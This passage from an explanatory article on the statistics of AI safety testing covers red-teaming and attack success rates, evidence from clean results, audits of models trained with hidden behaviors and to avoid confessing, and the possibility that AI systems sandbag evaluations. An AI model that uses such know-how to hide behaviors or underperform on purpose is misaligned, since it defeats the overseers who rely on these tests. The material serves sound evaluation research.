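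*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* takes the opposite side, arguing that it is "better to be candid than conservative". Cautious figures can lead to bad decisions when people use them in further calculations. A deployer choosing between an old filter with 3 failures in 10,000 tests and a new one with none in 1,000 would find upper bounds on their failure rates of about one in 1,300 and one in 330, and might keep the old filter only because it has had more tests. Both sides have a point, but about different decisions. A regulator deciding whether to approve a single system can reasonably ask whether it would be acceptable in the worst case. Someone choosing between two systems needs the best available estimate for each, along with its uncertainty.

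### A safety test at the end of training

High-confidence Safe RLHF (HC-RLHF) builds a statistical test into the training of a chatbot. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, published it in June 2025. Like Safe RLHF, it limits the average cost of the chatbot's answers. It has three steps:

1. Divide the prompts into a training set and a held-out set.
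2. Train the chatbot to be helpful under a deliberately pessimistic limit. The average cost plus a margin for sampling error has to stay below the real limit.
3. Let the finished chatbot answer the held-out prompts, and calculate an upper bound on its average cost. If the bound is within the limit, return the chatbot. If not, return the message "No Solution Found".

The margin in the second step makes it more likely that the chatbot will pass the third. It has to be generous, because training checks the same data over and over and can come to fit its quirks. The third step uses a standard formula, Student's t-test. If m held-out answers have an average cost C and a standard deviation s, the upper bound is

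C + t · s/√m

where t is about 1.28 for 90 percent confidence and large m. With 4,000 answers and a standard deviation of 5, the added term is 0.1. A chatbot with an average cost of −1 would pass a limit of zero easily. One with an average of −0.05 would fail, even though its measured average is within the limit, because its true average might not be.

Chittepu and colleagues prove that the method has at most a chosen probability, such as 10 percent, of returning a chatbot whose true average cost exceeds the limit. The proof assumes that the average over the held-out answers follows a bell curve, which is a reasonable approximation for thousands of answers. It also assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the data.

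The guarantee is about average cost, so it doesn't bound the rate of harmful answers. The chatbot in the earlier example, with an average cost of −0.8 and one harmful answer in ten, has a standard deviation of 3.6 and would pass the test comfortably on 4,000 held-out answers. The costs are also less meaningful than in Safe RLHF, because Chittepu and colleagues train their cost model only on comparisons between answers, without the extra terms that push harmful answers above zero and harmless ones below. Comparisons determine only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave the fit unchanged, and a limit of zero has no fixed connection to what raters consider harmful.

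The main test of the guarantee consisted of 30 runs of the method on a small model, each with 1,000 training prompts and a permitted error probability of 10 percent. None of the 30 resulting chatbots was unsafe by the method's own definition. By the Clopper-Pearson formula, 30 clean runs give an upper bound of 9.5 percent on the error probability, which only just supports the promised 10 percent. All 30 chatbots also passed the held-out test, so the experiment shows that the whole procedure produced acceptable models but provides little evidence about how well the test catches bad ones.

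Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF at five limits on average cost, from 0 down to −12. The HC-RLHF models met all five limits, but the Safe RLHF models missed the two strictest. Chittepu and colleagues ran this comparison only once. They also had GPT-4 compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It judged the HC-RLHF answer less harmful on 46 prompts and more harmful on 29. It judged the HC-RLHF answer more helpful on 55 prompts and less helpful on 30.

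A deployer who wants an upper bound on the rate of harmful answers could keep the held-out test but have people label each of its 4,000 answers as harmful or not. The Clopper-Pearson interval would then apply directly. If none of the answers were harmful, the upper bound would be about one in 1,300. If 40 were harmful, or 1 percent, it would be 1.3 percent.

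## What it shows when red-teaming finds nothing

The rule of three bounds the failure rate for requests like those in the test sample. Someone who wants instructions for making a poison may send an unusual request and, if refused, rephrase it, invent an innocent reason or just try again. Developers prepare for such users by red-teaming, a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail. Finding such an input shows at least one way the model can fail. If the search finds nothing, the model may be hard to break or the search may have been poor, and the result alone doesn't show which.

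### How testers attack a language model

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) trace the term "red-teaming" to the US military, which used it as early as the 1960s when it modeled the Soviet Union's behavior. Computer security specialists later borrowed it for exercises in which they imitate hackers. In AI it covers several quite different activities.

The simplest red-teaming method is to send the model a fixed set of harmful requests. A judge, often another language model, decides whether each answer is harmful, and the attack success rate is the share of requests that get a harmful answer. Developers also keep sets of jailbreak prompts. OpenAI reports that, on its own set of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. A fixed set makes such comparisons easy, but it contains only attacks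 that somebody has already thought of.

Human experts can invent new attacks. When the UK AI Security Institute attacked OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, OpenAI gave the testers unreleased prototypes, model variants with some guardrails removed, and access to the reasoning of its safety monitors. The institute was looking for universal jailbreaks, which work on almost any harmful request. In its tests of GPT-5.5, it found one that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

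In the third method, automated search, a program sends a prompt, reads the answer, changes the prompt and tries again until it gets past the defenses. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues surveyed, 14 used automated search. Another 20 relied on people alone, 42 had AI models help with the testing, and 28 targeted one aspect of a model, such as its weakness in less common languages.

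Red-teaming results can depend on the attack method. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) describes four families of automated attack on two Anthropic models, with 7,826 harmful goals. The models blocked nearly all the attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way. Most of the successful attacks kept adapting to the model's answers. A tester who had tried only the fixed disguises would have reported almost no successful attacks.

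### What an attack success rate measures

An attack success rate measures the model and the attacker together. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the number of tries made much of the difference between two attacks. The inventors of one jailbreak reported that it succeeded on 89 percent of requests to a Llama 2 model, compared with 31 percent for an older method. But they sampled 392 answers per request for their own method, with a second model picking out the most promising, and only one for the older method. If a single answer has a 1 percent chance of being harmful, the chance of at least one harmful answer in 392 is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or 98 percent.

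Chouldechova and colleagues sent plain requests, without any jailbreak, to a small Llama 2 model 50 times each, with the randomness of its answers turned up. The model gave at least one harmful answer to 83 percent of the requests. In an earlier comparison of 17 jailbreaks with a similar number of tries, the best reached 88 percent on that model and most stayed below 60 percent. A tester who samples one answer per request can therefore measure a low failure rate for a model that anyone could get harmful answers from by asking repeatedly.

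The measured rate of harmful answers also depends on the judge's errors. Suppose two models each give a harmful answer to half of all attacks, and the judge classifies 80 percent of each model's answers correctly. For the first model, the judge flags 76 percent of the harmful answers and 16 percent of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 46 percent. For the second, it flags 90 percent of the harmful answers and 30 percent of the harmless ones, so the measured rate is 60 percent. The second model looks worse only because the judge makes different errors on its answers.

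Some of the "harmful" requests in public test sets aren't harmful. One set included a question about how the paid subscriptions of adult websites work. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities had an answer that would clearly violate OpenAI's policy. People can also disagree about whether a particular case is a jailbreak. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that shortly after Anthropic launched Fable 5, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak.

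### Why skeptics distrust a clean result

CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, published a critique of red-teaming in 2025 that drew on a workshop of testers and officials. A company that promises to red-team a model is promising to measure its safety, but people often hear an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards. Red-teaming can reveal weaknesses but can't rule them out, as Dijkstra said of testing and bugs. CSET recommends treating the results as "a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions". The results go out of date when the developer changes the model or its guardrails. They may also leave out failures that arise only when the model is used with other software, such as a search engine.

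Feffer and colleagues argue that offering red-teaming as the answer to every risk "verges on security theater", or precautions that reassure people more than they protect them. Their evidence includes six exercises on models such as GPT-4 and early versions of Claude. Paid members of the public typically had 30 to 50 minutes per task, and some kept returning to kinds of harm that were easy to produce. Harder kinds may have gone untested, so finding no examples of them may only mean that nobody tried to produce them.

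All six exercises found problematic behavior, and none led to a decision not to release the model. That supports the charge that red-teaming is theater if the developers did too little about what they learned, but Feffer and colleagues often couldn't tell from the published reports whether this was so. They also say that in every case red-teaming exposed harmful behavior that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They object mainly to vague claims about what a red team has established.

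The most far-reaching objection comes from Barnett and Thiergart (2024) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* distinguishes lower bounds on what a model can do from upper bounds. If a model breaks into a test computer, it can do at least that much, which is a lower bound. A failed attempt doesn't establish an upper bound, because testers may not have drawn out the model's full ability, and no principled method exists to check whether they did.

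In one benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 percent of buffer overflows, a common type of security flaw. A project called Naptime connected the same model to better supporting software, which raised the rate to 71 percent on the first attempt and 100 percent with several attempts.

The 5 percent may well have been accurate for the model in its original setup. More runs of that setup would have narrowed the confidence interval around 5 percent without revealing the other 95 percent. The Clopper-Pearson interval bounds how often a fixed procedure makes a model fail, while Barnett and Thiergart ask what the best possible procedure could achieve.

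Barnett and Thiergart make a partial exception for misuse by people. Testers only have to find more of what a model can do than attackers will. This is possible in principle if testers have advantages that attackers lack, such as the unguarded variants that OpenAI gave to the UK institute, and if nobody steals the model's weights. In 2024, they thought evaluations fell well short of this. They make no such exception for an AI system that acts on its own, because it might have abilities that no tester brought out, or might perform badly in tests on purpose.

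### How far a clean result shifts the odds

In July 2026, Kaur accepted many of these criticisms but said that dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless was an overcorrection. Kaur proposed instead calculating how much evidence a clean result provides.

The calculation compares two possibilities. Either the model is unsafe, with a harm rate of p_u per prompt, or it is acceptable, with a lower rate of p_s. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the test result is if the model is unsafe than if it is acceptable. With n independent prompts, an unsafe model produces a clean result with probability (1 − p_u)ⁿ and an acceptable one with probability (1 − p_s)ⁿ, so the ratio for a clean result is

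Λ₀ = [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ

The deployer updates the odds that the model is unsafe by multiplying them by the ratio Λ₀. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio close to zero is strong evidence that the model is acceptable.

Kaur works this out for 520 prompts, the size of a widely used public test set called AdvBench, and assumes that an acceptable model fails half as often as an unsafe one. In the first case, an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 100 and an acceptable model on 1 in 200. The unsafe model has a 0.54 percent chance of a clean result and the acceptable model has a 7.4 percent chance, so the likelihood ratio is 0.073. After a clean result, a deployer who started with even odds would put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 7 percent.

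If an unsafe model fails on 1 prompt in 1,000, it has a 59 percent chance of getting through 520 prompts without a failure, compared with 77 percent for a safe model. A deployer who thought the model was 50 percent likely to be unsafe would lower that estimate only to 44 percent after seeing no failures. The change is small because such an unsafe model would average only about half a failure in 520 prompts. If it failed on 1 prompt in 100, it would average about five, and seeing none would be surprising.

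The calculation compares only the two possibilities the tester named. In the first example, even the acceptable model would produce a clean result only 7.4 percent of the time, so the tested model may fail much less often than 1 time in 200, or the judge may be missing failures.

How small the ratio must be depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying an acceptable one, and the odds start out even, Kaur's rule requires a ratio of at most 0.01. Even at a harm rate of 1 in 100, a clean result on 520 prompts doesn't meet that requirement, though one on 915 prompts does. For rarer harms, the number of prompts needed soon becomes impractical. If 100,000 prompts are the most that anyone can run, a clean result can't halve the odds that the model is unsafe when the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. In such cases, Kaur advises relying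 on other kinds of evidence rather than asking for larger benchmarks.

### A clean result compared with a single failure

The same method gives the strength of a test with exactly one failure:

Λ₁ = (p_u/p_s) · [(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]ⁿ⁻¹

The first factor is 2 in Kaur's examples, because a model with twice the harm rate is twice as likely to fail on any given prompt. The second factor is the effect of the other 519 prompts, which the model passed. Each pass is slight evidence for the lower harm rate, while the one failure is stronger evidence for the higher rate. The table shows how strongly each result favors one possibility over the other.

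| Harm rate of an unsafe model | No failures in 520 prompts | One failure in 520 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 13.7 to 1 for acceptable | 6.8 to 1 for acceptable |
| 1 in 200 | 3.7 to 1 for acceptable | 1.8 to 1 for acceptable |
| 1 in 750 | 1.41 to 1 for acceptable | 1.41 to 1 for unsafe |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.30 to 1 for acceptable | 1.54 to 1 for unsafe |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.03 to 1 for acceptable | 1.95 to 1 for unsafe |

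The two results are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 1 in 750. The clean result is stronger above that rate, because failures should have turned up, while the single failure is stronger below it, because most models would have passed. This threshold is inversely proportional to the number of prompts, so a test with 5,200 prompts would lower it to about 1 in 7,500.

Kaur emphasizes that a clean result can outweigh a failure, but this is less surprising than it sounds for most of the range above the crossing point. At 1 in 100, an unsafe model should fail about five times and an acceptable one two or three times, so a single failure is evidence that the model is acceptable, and a clean result is stronger evidence. The two results support opposite conclusions, with the clean one the stronger evidence, only between about 1 in 750 and 1 in 375.

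A single failure is also weak evidence in this table because the question is which of two failure rates is correct. If the question is instead whether the model can produce a certain output at all, one reproducible failure nearly settles it. When a test procedure gives a false alarm once in 100 times, a reproduced failure multiplies by 100 the odds that the model can produce the output. When the output is rare, a clean result barely changes those odds, so 520 clean prompts give little support to a deployer's claim that failures can't occur.

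### Searches that can tell safe models from unsafe ones

A skilled attacker can get much stronger evidence from far fewer tries. Let q₁ be the chance that a search succeeds against an unsafe model, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. If n independent searches all fail, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₀ = [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ

Kaur calls the strength of the evidence from a single failed search its discrimination. Suppose a search succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. A failed search is then one-ninth as likely with an unsafe model as with an acceptable one. That is as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts would provide at a harm rate of 1 in 1,000.

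If the search instead succeeds against 90 percent of unsafe models and 85 percent of acceptable ones, a failed search has a ratio of 0.10/0.15, or two thirds. Even five failed searches in a row give only 0.13, which is weaker evidence than one failure of the more selective search. If the search succeeds against both kinds of model equally often, the ratio is 1 and a failure gives the deployer no evidence either way. This can happen when the judge flags harmless answers or when the requests were never harmful. All three searches succeed against 90 percent of unsafe models, so a tester who reports only that figure leaves out the more important one, the success rate against acceptable models.

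Kaur's percentages are illustrations, and a real search may not come close to 90 against 10. Suppose one model fails twice as often as the other. A random search long enough to find a failure in the worse model 90 percent of the time would also find one in the better model 68 percent of the time. To distinguish them much better, the attacker has to exploit a weakness that unsafe models have and acceptable ones mostly lack.

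### Why a whole campaign counts as one trial

An expert who sends a model 100 prompts, each based on the answer to the last, has run one trial by Kaur's count, because the prompts aren't independent. If the expert starts from a wrong idea about the model's weak point, all 100 may fail for the same reason. A second trial requires a different person or random seed, with nothing carried over from the first.

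The upper bound depends heavily on what counts as one trial. If the expert's 100 failed prompts were independent tests, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 3 percent. If they count as one campaign, the upper bound on the chance that the next campaign succeeds is 95 percent, which is almost no information. Ten failed campaigns would lower that bound to 26 percent. Kaur thinks testers are most likely to misuse the method in their own favor by counting each prompt in a campaign as a trial.

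One red-teaming campaign that finds nothing can still be good evidence of safety if the testers know that such campaigns usually succeed against unsafe models. To measure how often they succeed, testers need a positive control, a model they already know to be unsafe. Kaur says that laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. For instance, Anthropic writes of its Mythos 5.1 model that monitoring "did not find any instances of sandbagging", which is deliberate underperformance. To judge how strong this evidence is, a reader would need to know how often the same monitoring catches a model that does sandbag.

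Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues measured detection rates of this kind in *AuditBench* (2026). They trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and to avoid confessing it. An automated investigator then questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about what was wrong with it. The investigator identified the behavior in 35.5 percent of runs using ordinary chat alone, and in 58.0 percent with the best of the extra tools, which used a second AI model to write varied opening texts for the target to continue.

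A failed run with the best tool would have a likelihood ratio of 0.42 even if the investigator never reported the behavior in a model that lacked it. A deployer who started at even odds would still put the chance that the model has the behavior at 30 percent. The true ratio would be closer to 1, because an investigator with ten guesses and no penalty for wrong ones will sometimes report the behavior in a model that lacks it.

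Detection rates also differed widely between behaviors, which the averages don't show. With ordinary chat, the investigator detected a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a planted habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If the investigator makes no false accusations, a run that finds nothing has a ratio of about 1/16 for the first behavior and 0.73 for the second, so a clean audit is much stronger evidence that the first is absent. Detection also depended on how the models had learned the behavior, so a control is informative only about models that resemble it. The best tool succeeded in more than 80 percent of runs on models that had learned the behavior from written descriptions. On models that had learned it from sample conversations and had the stronger training against confessing, the tool was hardly better than ordinary chat.

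CSET suggests that a test of a model's guardrails should perhaps always include an unguarded version for comparison, which would be a useful minimum. But an unguarded model is easy to break, so breaking it mainly confirms that the judge recognizes a harmful answer. It is little evidence that the same testers would find a rare gap in a guarded model. Kaur adds that the acceptable model's rate, q₀, is even harder to estimate, because testers would need a model they know is acceptable.

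### Certificates for whole conversations

Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *How Catastrophic is Your LLM?*, handle the attacker differently, by making the attack part of the claim. Their method, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, bounds the probability of harm in a conversation drawn at random from a stated distribution. Each trial is a complete conversation, so a question can depend on earlier answers while the conversations stay independent of one another. The method has five steps:

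1. Choose a harmful goal, such as instructions for making a toxin. Wang and colleagues used 68 goals in their main tests, 28 chemical or biological and 40 in cybercrime.
2. Have language models write 100 questions that approach the goal indirectly. For explosives, one might start with Alfred Nobel's contribution to history.
3. Link questions that are similar in meaning without being near-duplicates, which produces a graph of plausible conversations.
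4. Draw 50 conversations of five questions each, by a fixed rule.
5. Have GPT-4o judge whether any answer gives away the goal, and convert the count into a 95 percent Clopper-Pearson interval.

They tried four rules for drawing conversations. The first picks questions at random and puts a jailbreak in front of each with 20 percent probability. The second follows links in the graph, and the third does the same but ends on a question close to the goal. The fourth imitates an adaptive attacker, who tends to move closer to the goal after an answer and to back off after a refusal. The table shows the results for cybercrime under three of the rules, as medians over the 40 goals.

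| Model | Random questions with jailbreaks | Linked questions ending near the goal | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier | 0–7.1% | 0.1–10.6% | 0–7.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2.8–20.5% | 19.5–46.7% | 19.5–46.7% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 8.6–31.4% | 30.9–59.7% | 31.8–60.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.1–93.5% | 54.3–81.3% | 54.3–81.3% |

DeepSeek-R1 complied with the jailbreaks most often of these four models. Claude Sonnet 4 mostly resisted them but was more likely to comply when a conversation led up to the goal step by step. A tester who used only the first rule would have greatly underestimated the risk from Claude Sonnet 4.

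The lower ends of these intervals are strong findings. Under the first rule, DeepSeek-R1 gave harmful output for a typical cybercrime goal in at least 72 percent of conversations, with high confidence. The upper ends are much less useful as evidence of safety. Even the best possible result, 50 conversations with no harmful output, gives an upper end of 7.1 percent, so the true rate could still be about 1 in 14. To get the upper end below 1 in 10,000 with the same formula, Wang and colleagues would have needed about 37,000 conversations with no harmful output for each goal.

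Each certificate also depends on how the researchers set up the test. Longer conversations raised the bounds for several models, while using 50 or 150 questions per goal instead of 100 made little difference. GPT-4o's mistakes as a judge directly affect the results. DeepSeek-R1 and Mistral-Large, the two models with the highest measured risk, also wrote many of the questions, which might have made the questions easier for them to answer. The bounds don't cover an attacker who asks something outside the graph, or who chooses the most damaging conversation instead of a random one.

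Another approach starts by bounding the risk in each turn. If every answer is safe with a probability of at least 99 percent, whatever came before, a conversation of 100 turns is safe with a probability of at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes a tighter calculation. It groups similar stretches of conversation and bounds the risk within each group separately from the risk of moving between groups.

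### Agents that can try again

When an AI agent has a long task, what a clean result shows depends on what the agent loses when it fails. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a published test in which two of Google's Gemini 1.0 models had to implement a research paper. The testers divided the task into four milestones and started each model ten times at the beginning of each milestone. Each model failed all 40 of its runs. The paper calculates how many attempts an agent with this record could make before its chance of completing the whole task might exceed 1 percent.

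If the chance of passing a milestone were 8.8 percent, the probability of 40 failures in a row would be 2.5 percent, so 8.8 percent is the upper bound at 97.5 percent confidence when all four milestones are equally hard. Suppose that every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, so that it has to pass four milestones in a row. The probability of doing so from any given starting point is 0.088⁴, or about 0.006 percent. An agent with 169 attempts has 166 possible starting points, and adding up their probabilities gives just under 1 percent. A more exact calculation by computer shows that the agent's chance of success stays below 1 percent for up to 185 attempts.

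If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, it needs only four successes anywhere in the sequence. Ten attempts contain 210 possible sets of four, so the chance of finishing is already about 0.8 percent, and an eleventh attempt takes it above 1 percent. The same 40 failures therefore support a 1 percent limit on that chance for 185 attempts if the agent must start over after each failure, but for only ten if it keeps its progress.

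Both figures assume that the limit remains 8.8 percent at every milestone, whatever happened earlier in the attempt. That assumption fails if the milestones share a hidden cause. Suppose that a chance event at the start of a session, such as the agent's first choice of plan, decides whether it passes all four milestones or none. The 40 failures would still be consistent with 8.8 percent of sessions passing all four, so the agent's chance of completing the task without a single failure could be 8.8 percent instead of 0.006 percent.

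## Whether failures too rare to observe can be estimated

A tester who records only whether each answer was a failure needs about 3 million clean answers to bound the failure rate at one in a million. The tester may need fewer if they can read the probability that a language model calculates for every possible next token before it picks one. From those probabilities, they can work out that a particular harmful answer has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, without waiting for it to appear. If the probability of failure also rises in a regular way from ordinary prompts to more dangerous ones, a thousand prompts might be enough to forecast the failure probability of the worst prompt in a million.

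A failure can be rare because the model seldom gives the harmful answer, even to a prompt that can trigger it, or because users seldom send such a prompt. Measuring probabilities helps a great deal when the answer is rare, but when the prompt is rare, it helps only if untested prompts follow the same pattern as the tested ones. Skeptics can object that they may not, since measurements on the tested prompts won't reveal a kind of failure that only other prompts trigger.

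### Many answers to one prompt

A prompt's elicitation probability, as Jones and colleagues define it, is the chance that one sampled answer to that prompt is a failure. The simplest way to estimate it is to send the prompt many times and count the failures. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, did this with Gemma 3N, a small open model, at several temperatures. Temperature controls how random the choice of each token is. The model failed in about 7.6 percent of answers at a temperature of 1.0 and 6.8 percent at 0.7. At zero, where it always takes the most probable token, it still failed in about 5.5 percent.

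Broadwater found intermittent failures even at temperature zero, including in a comparison of four models, although in principle a model at that setting gives the same answer every time. A likely cause of the variation is that small rounding differences in the hardware change which token the model picks when two are almost equally likely. One safe answer at temperature zero therefore doesn't prove that a prompt is safe.

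The comparison used about 225 prompts. When each model answered each prompt three times, 82 percent of the model-prompt pairs produced no failures. With up to 100 answers, some of those prompts did produce failures, and most estimates settled only after 20 to 50 answers. A prompt that fails 5 percent of the time has an 86 percent chance of passing three tries.

Tests with few answers per prompt underestimate how many prompts can fail, so Broadwater is partly right to conclude that they underestimate the risk. But if the answers are independent, these tests don't underestimate the average failure rate, because the expected share of failures is the same with three answers per prompt as with 100. A tester who can collect 3,000 answers and wants to bound the average rate should get each one from a different prompt. Repeating prompts helps identify which ones are dangerous and how dangerous they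 are.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) drew 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests from five small open models, without using jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, with its most probable wording, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. After 10,000 tries, it had given at least one harmful answer to 74 percent. For Olmo 3 7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. The models' ranking also depended on the number of tries, with Llama 3.1 8B looking safer than Qwen 2.5 7B after a few tries but less safe after 1,000.

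That took more than 3 million answers per model, and it still can't measure probabilities much below one in 10,000.

### Sampling from a less safe version

Importance sampling, an old statistical technique, needs far fewer answers. The tester draws answers from a second model that fails more often and then corrects for the difference. Let p(x) be the probability of an answer x under the model of interest, and q(x) its probability under the less safe model. With k answers, the estimate is

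(1/k) Σ [p(x)/q(x)] · h(x)

where h(x) is 1 if the answer is harmful and 0 if it isn't.

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer to some prompt once in 10,000 times, and a less safe version does so once in five. A tester who samples 500 answers from the chatbot will most likely see no failures, but 500 answers from the less safe version will include about 100. If the less safe version is 2,000 times as likely as the chatbot to give each of those harmful answers, the tester counts each one as 1/2,000 of a failure. The total is 0.05 failures in 500 answers, or one in 10,000, which is the chatbot's true rate.

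Angell and colleagues make the less safe version from the chatbot itself. They compare the chatbot's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, then partly remove that direction while the chatbot writes. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than ordinary sampling for similar accuracy, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. It also worked for two faults that appear in answers to harmless questions, flattering the user and making up facts. The reduction in answers needed was larger for flattery, which was rarer.

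The formula is right on average, but a single estimate can be badly wrong when the two models fail in different ways. Suppose half of the chatbot's harmful answers are of a type that the less safe version writes only once in 100,000 times. A sample of 500 will almost always contain none of them, and the estimate will be half the true value. About once in 200 such samples, one will appear with a weight of 5 and make the estimate about 100 times too high. To reduce this problem, Angell and colleagues keep the less safe version close to the original. They can blend the two models' token probabilities or let the less safe version write only the beginning of an answer, and they use a tenth of the requests to choose the settings.

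They checked the results against counts from 10,000 ordinary answers. These counts are noisy, since ten failures in 10,000 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about one in 2,100 to one in 540. The comparison also leaves out requests for which the count was zero, so it doesn't cover the rarest failures. One of their estimates, for a request to Microsoft's Phi-4 model, is 5 in a trillion. Nobody could confirm that by counting, and the true probability could be much higher if the less safe version missed the main way Phi-4 fails on that request.

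Any mistakes made by the AI model that judges the answers also carry over into the estimates. The method requires the weights of the model being tested, so a deployer who uses a model through another company's service can't apply it without that company's help.

### Adding up harmful answers

Importance sampling gives an estimate that varies with the answers randomly drawn. A tester who wants only a lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer can avoid random sampling. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, from July 2026, treats all possible answers to a prompt as a tree. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities along its path. A program explores part of the tree and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds to get the lower bound.

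If the program finds three separate harmful answers with probabilities of 1, 2 and 1 in 10 million, the chance of a harmful answer is at least 4 in 10 million. Any harmful answers it hasn't found can only raise that chance. The program chooses branches partly by how closely the model's internal state resembles its state when it writes harmful answers. If this resemblance is a poor guide, the program finds fewer harmful answers, and the lower bound is smaller but still correct.

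An upper bound must allow for the possibility that every unexplored answer is harmful. The program could subtract the probabilities of the harmless answers it has found from 1, but any one long answer is usually so improbable that thousands of them would barely lower the bound. The upper bounds in the July 2026 work therefore come from random sampling and the Clopper-Pearson interval, and they hold only with a stated confidence.

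In one experiment, the program tried to get dangerous information out of Llama 3.2 3B with a budget of 1,000 tokens. The model sampled from its ten most probable tokens at a temperature of 1.0. The program found a guaranteed lower bound of about one in 2.4 million on the probability of a harmful answer. Random sampling with the same budget found no harmful answer and gave an interval from zero to 5.2 percent. More sampling could easily lower that upper bound, since the budget was tiny.

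The contrast between making bad behavior rarer and showing that it is absent is a numerical version of Dijkstra's point that testing can show the presence of bugs but not their absence. If a model has any chance of giving a harmful answer to a prompt, the claim that it can't is false, even if nobody has seen that answer in ordinary use.

A failure can be provably possible but too rare to matter in practice. At a temperature of 0.2, the lower bound in the same experiment was about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹. If that were the true probability and all 10 million daily requests were this one prompt, the first failure would occur after about 700 million years on average. At a temperature of 1.0, the same traffic would produce at least four harmful answers a day.

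The program counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three listed phrases, so a refusal that mentioned one would also have counted. The bound therefore proves only that the model can produce text containing one of those phrases.

### Small changes in wording

Even an exact probability for one prompt poorly predicts how the model behaves when users phrase the request differently. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 harmful requests, without trying to get past the safety training. One request, about spreading hostility toward foreigners, had an estimated chance of roughly one in 8 million of getting a harmful answer from Llama 3.1 8B. For the paraphrase most likely to get a harmful answer, the chance was 28 percent.

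Choosing the worst of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the difference between the worst paraphrase and the original wording, so the researchers checked with fresh answers. Of 100 requests, 11 got at least one harmful answer in 100 tries with the original wording, and 61 did with the worst paraphrase. A deployer therefore needs to know how elicitation probabilities are distributed across the prompts users might send, especially how high the highest ones are.

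### A straight line through the ten highest scores

In February 2025, Jones and colleagues proposed a way to forecast the highest elicitation probability in a large deployment from a much smaller test. They assume that the test prompts come from the same distribution as the deployment prompts. The method has five steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability p of every test prompt.
2. Turn each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which is higher for more dangerous prompts.
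3. Keep the ten highest scores. In a test with 1,000 prompts, the highest represents the worst prompt in 1,000, and the tenth highest represents the worst in 100.
4. Fit a straight line to these ten points, with the score on one axis and the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high on the other.
5. Extend the line to the worst prompt in n, where n is the number of prompts in the deployment.

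If S(ψ) is the share of prompts that score above ψ, the line is log S(ψ) = aψ + b, with a negative slope a. Setting the share to 1/n gives the forecast:

ψ = −(log n + b)/a

With the double logarithm, a straight line means that every tenfold increase in the number of prompts shrinks the exponent by the same factor when each probability is written as a power of ten. For example, if the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁶, the exponent has shrunk to three quarters of its size. The forecast assumes that each further tenfold increase will shrink it to three quarters again.

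| Prompts | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | −8 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 (from the test) | −6 | 1 in 1 million |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −4.5 | 1 in 32,000 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −3.4 | 1 in 2,400 |
| 1 million (forecast) | −2.5 | 1 in 340 |

No test prompt in this example has more than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a failure, so a yes-or-no test would almost certainly show no failures. The forecast is still that a deployment with a million prompts will include one that produces a failure about once in 340 tries.

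Extreme value theory gives a reason to expect a straight line. For many distributions, the largest value in a big sample approximately follows a curve called the Gumbel distribution, and the upper end of that curve is a straight line on these axes. The theory also allows two other families of curves, which would not give a straight line. Jones and colleagues prefer the Gumbel partly by analogy with training, where a language model's errors shrink in a similarly regular way as developers add computing power. The analogy is suggestive, but experiments are needed to test whether the line fits.

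### How accurate the forecasts were

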